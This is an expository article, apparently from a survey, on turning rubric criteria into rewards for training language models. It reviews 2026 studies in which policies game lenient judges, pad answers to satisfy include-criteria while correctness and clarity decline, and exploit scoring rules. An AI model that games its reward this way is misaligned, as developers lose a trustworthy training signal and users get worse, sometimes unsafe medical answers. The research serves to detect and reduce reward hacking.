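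Softer rules make more difference when the judge gives graded scores. Suppose one summary scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for coverage and 0.2 for brevity, and another scores 0.6 on all three. The first has the higher average (0.67 to 0.60), but the second has the higher minimum (0.60 to 0.20) and the higher smooth minimum (0.60 to 0.41).

Some smooth rules can lower the combined score when one of the individual scores improves. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) gives a soft maximum that averages the scores after weighting each by exp(α × score), where a larger α makes the rule sharper. Reversing the sign of α in the weights gives a soft minimum. With α = 5, the first summary has a combined score of 0.240. Raising its accuracy from 0.9 to 1.0 lowers the combined score to 0.234, because the higher accuracy score gets less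 weight in the average. A policy trained on this reward could therefore increase it by making its best feature slightly worse. Armstrong's version never falls when a score improves.

### Soft maximin

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst score is highest. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2022), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, tested softer versions that give priority to losses without ignoring gains. Their most successful one transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

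f(x) = ln(1 + x) if x is above 0, and 1 − exp(−x) otherwise.

Suppose a plan raises one objective from 0 to 3 and lowers another from 0 to −2. The plain sum is +1, but the transformed sum is 1.4 − 6.4 = −5.0, so the agent does nothing. If the loss is only 0.5, the transformed sum is +0.7 and the agent carries out the plan. Strict maximin would reject both plans.

The rule needs a zero point that separates gains from losses. Rubric scores between 0 and 1 never fall below zero, and on that scale the logarithm favours balanced scores only slightly, so the summary with the poor brevity score still beats the balanced one by 1.47 to 1.41. A developer would first have to decide what score counts as acceptable, which for a vague criterion is another arbitrary choice.

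Smith and his colleagues tested soft maximin in four small grid worlds, where an agent earned reward for finishing a task and lost some for side effects, such as dropping bottles. They compared it with a plain sum and with a threshold rule that first brings side effects within a limit and then pursues the task. During training, soft maximin did best in two worlds. In the one with breakable bottles, it averaged 6.5, against 1.8 for the threshold rule and 1.5 for the sum. It did much worse than the threshold rule in a world where the agent had to push a box out of its way, averaging −10.3 against 10.8. In the fourth world, all three rules scored within two points of each other. Smith and his colleagues suggest that preventing any single measure from dominating could weaken Goodhart's law, but they did not test this.

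### Failures of the judge

Rubric rewards can fail in two ways even when the combining rule is sensible. The judge may credit a criterion the response doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to tell these failures apart.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models then scored the trained model's responses using the same rubrics. Because the criteria and the scoring formula were identical, any gap between the training judge's score and the panel's had to come from the judging.

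With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score levelled off. At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the weight of the criteria newly credited by the training judge was rejected by all three panel members. With the weak judge, this share grew during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The stronger judge therefore removed most, but not all, of the problem.

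Both judges made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions. In 36% of the wrongly credited cases, the criterion demanded several things and the judge gave credit for meeting only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had stated it. The rest were loose matches, such as accepting a related concept or the right general topic.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested judges more directly by taking 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion and having a language model delete everything that met it, leaving only generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion 82% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 70% of the time. When the language model deleted generic statements instead, the judges still gave credit 93% and 95% of the time, respectively, so the required content affected their verdicts, but not by much.

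Loose wording can make such errors more likely. If a criterion asks for a response that "considers the patient's location", a judge may accept a remark that guidelines vary by region. The judge is less likely to accept that remark if the criterion says "asks for the patient's location". Fan and Yoon revise wording of this kind between stages of training. For each criterion, they also have the judge rate whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. The criterion's score is the lowest of the three ratings. On a test of medical research questions, the full method raised accuracy by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed rubric and judge. The method also added extra training prompts and an automatic quiz on the response's facts, so we can't tell from these results how much using the lowest rating contributed.

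Developers can also look for the point to stop training without a panel of expensive judges. Mahmoud's team had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability the same policy assigned to those answers without the rubric. In every run, this probability peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score, whereas the weak judge's score kept rising almost to the end.

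### Failures of the rubric

A judge that applied every criterion correctly could still reward worse answers. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the three frontier models compared the trained policy's answers with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubrics.

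On seven-point scales, the trained policy's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Looking for an explanation, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was on things to include and only 8.6% on avoiding faults. During training, satisfaction of the criteria for things to include rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the criteria for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

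Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. The policy can therefore raise its score by writing more, while the qualities the rubric barely covers get worse, as we would expect from the theorem on omitted features. The rubrics needed criteria that could detect this decline. Giving the two kinds of criteria equal weight would not have exposed it, since a gain of 14.9 points still outweighs a loss of 2.0.

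This explanation rests on correlations, because the researchers did not change the balance of the criteria and retrain. They also ran each configuration only once. However, the quality scores also fell when they repeated the comparison on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians.

### Same criteria, different rule

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the kind of experiment that Mahmoud's team did not run, but it tests the rule for combining criteria instead of the criteria themselves. It trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical prompts and measured their coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, and resembles what training rewards. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral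 clearly instead of burying it. Neither policy was trained on these separate criteria.

With a weighted sum, the smaller model's coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

Edits to the untrained model's answers show why. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. Mentioning an item is easier than making the correct decision, but criteria for either can earn the same reward.

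The paper's alternative, ProRubric, groups each prompt's criteria into two to five stages of a medical consultation. In the basic form of ProRubric, a stage earns credit only if the response meets every criterion in it. If success on each criterion is independent, the value of raising the policy's success rate on one criterion is proportional to the chance that it meets all the others in that stage. For example, if the policy meets an easy criterion 90% of the time and a hard one in the same stage 20% of the time, a gain of one percentage point on the hard criterion is worth 4.5 times as much as the same gain on the easy one. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the two gains would be worth the same.

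ProRubric also adds a failure clause to each group, naming something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers tested several variants on the smaller model to separate the effects.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in joint groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
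| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss. Halving the response length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost nothing, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. A KL penalty with λ = 0.04 restored appropriateness only by keeping the policy close to the untrained model, which also removed the gain in coverage.

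The last two rows bear directly on vague goals. In this experiment, awarding each group all its credit or none worked no better than letting the judge choose among four levels. The important change was to stop adding up separate scores for each criterion. Giving the whole list a single overall score also avoided this, and performed about as well as ProRubric.

Every rubric-trained policy in the table still scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can earn reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. The paper points out that the untrained model's cautious answers fail most of the case-specific criteria, so some trade-off between the two measures may be reasonable. But on HealthBench's physician criteria, even the best new rule only made the decline smaller.

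Under a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, regrouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Science criteria often require a response to derive something rather than just mention it, and the paper suggests that a long list of such criteria is too much for the judge to assess at once.

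Mahmoud's team attributed the decline in quality to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to the weighted sum. Both explanations can be right. Regrouping the existing criteria helped, but most of the loss remained, and missing criteria could explain much of it.

### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every training step. If a criterion rewards a "well-organized" answer, the policy may learn to begin every answer with a bulleted summary. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for every response to a prompt so that the responses' scores remain comparable.

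A stronger judge that played no part in training scored the outputs as a measure of quality. For an 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical cases, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. Gold rewards followed the same pattern in earlier experiments on learned reward models. Over steps 400 to 600, the stronger judge's score averaged 28.2% when training used all the criteria and 30.1% with dropout, which removed about half of them. On science questions, it averaged 50.4% without dropout and 57.4% with it.

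Peak medical performance was almost the same with dropout (31.5%) and without it (31.2%). Dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak, so a developer who could stop training at the peak would gain little from it. On average, each criterion also keeps its relative influence on training. Dropout is therefore closer to a soft optimiser than to a new specification of the goal.

Randomly dropping criteria during training has less effect when some of them are duplicates. If three criteria ask for clear structure in different words and each is dropped independently half the time, the reward for clear structure disappears on only one step in eight. Dropping the three together removes it on half the steps. Dropping similar criteria together produced better scores than dropping criteria independently, at each model size and in both subjects. Dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than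 dropping none, perhaps because the remaining ones no longer covered every aspect of quality.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the responses in each group. This ended at 27.0%, below ordinary training. They think this is because such criteria are often the ones the policy is learning to exploit. They ran each condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

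### Equal weights, unequal influence

Judges can report how confident they are that a response meets a criterion, instead of answering yes or no. Equal weights then no longer give criteria equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for responses that meet it minus the average for those that don't.

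Suppose the judge scores summaries on two criteria. For "names the author", it gives an average of 8 to summaries that meet the criterion and −8 to those that don't. For "leaves out minor details", the averages are only 1 and −1. Meeting the first criterion therefore raises the score by 16 and meeting the second raises it by 2, so the first has eight times the influence. Judges tend to give less extreme scores on ambiguous criteria, so the vague parts of a goal may count for less than the developer intended.

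Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the results worse when Fan and colleagues tested it using correct labels for which responses met which criteria. The share of response groups that a 7-billion-parameter judge ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. Part of the reason is that dividing by a small gain magnifies the noise. If both criteria in the example have random errors of about 2, the rescaled errors are about 0.125 for naming the author and 1 for leaving out details.

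They therefore limit how much any one criterion can contribute to the difference between two responses, without making the gains equal. Of the rules they compared, this one gave the most accurate rankings and the best writing score when used in training. Turning the original scores into yes/no verdicts cut the share of perfectly ranked groups on the first dataset to 31.4%, largely because verdicts create ties. This favours keeping graded scores. But they define the correct ranking by the number of criteria each response meets. This assumes that meeting easy criteria can make up for failing critical ones, which was not true in the medical experiments.

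### Do finer criteria help?

The best argument for finer criteria is that a coarse rubric may give excellent and merely good responses the same score. Zhang's team analysed how much such errors affect the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Suppose a response's true quality is the share of the reference policy's responses that it beats, so the reference policy averages 0.5. If a proxy reverses the order of the worst 40% of responses and ranks the rest correctly, the optimal policy averages 0.80 with a penalty weight λ of 0.2, and 0.99 with λ = 0.01. If the proxy reverses the best 40% instead, the same reduction in λ lowers the average from 0.70 to 0.61, because the policy concentrates on responses that the proxy ranks wrongly.

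To make rubrics better at telling answers apart, Zhang and colleagues collected answers from stronger models, took the two that scored highest under the current rubric, and asked a language model how they differed. These differences became new or sharper criteria, and the process could then be repeated. On medical prompts, a policy trained with the initial rubrics beat a stronger Qwen model 21.7% of the time. Refining the rubrics raised this to 22.4% with one pair of good answers, 26.5% with one pair of better answers, and 34.4% with four varied pairs of better answers. On general prompts, the full procedure raised the win rate from 31.3% to 39.7%.

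GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the winners. The researchers chose this to isolate the effect of refinement, so the win rates don't measure whether the finer criteria match what people want. The policy's HealthBench score also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351, but that score measures coverage, and the weighted-sum experiment showed that coverage can rise while appropriateness falls.

Adding detail to a rubric doesn't by itself close loopholes. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a rubric that checks whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their method uses one language model to find bad responses that satisfy the whole rubric and another to repair the rubric, for up to seven rounds. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics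 written in one step, 71.0% and 73.0% for two methods that write detailed checklists, and 74.0% for Zhang's method. Accuracy was 72.8% when the researchers kept the method's constructed responses but stopped looking for ways to cheat the rubric. Policies trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, which suggests the gains carry over to training. Finer criteria seem to help most when they are chosen to expose a known weakness.

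Splitting a vague goal into several criteria does not necessarily make it less vague. An exact word limit replaces the original request instead of clarifying it, and a criterion such as "leaves out minor details" has borderline cases of its own. A judge that must answer yes or no applies a cutoff to those cases that nobody chose, and another judge may apply a different one. Splitting the goal can still show which part of it is in doubt. For example, a 140-word summary may clearly state the main finding and avoid repetition, so that only its length is in dispute.

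Each extra criterion that earns its own reward gives the policy another way to make up for failing a more important one. The medical results suggest that having the judge read all the criteria and give one overall score could keep the detail without creating that incentive. In science, however, where the criteria were more demanding, this recovered little of the loss.
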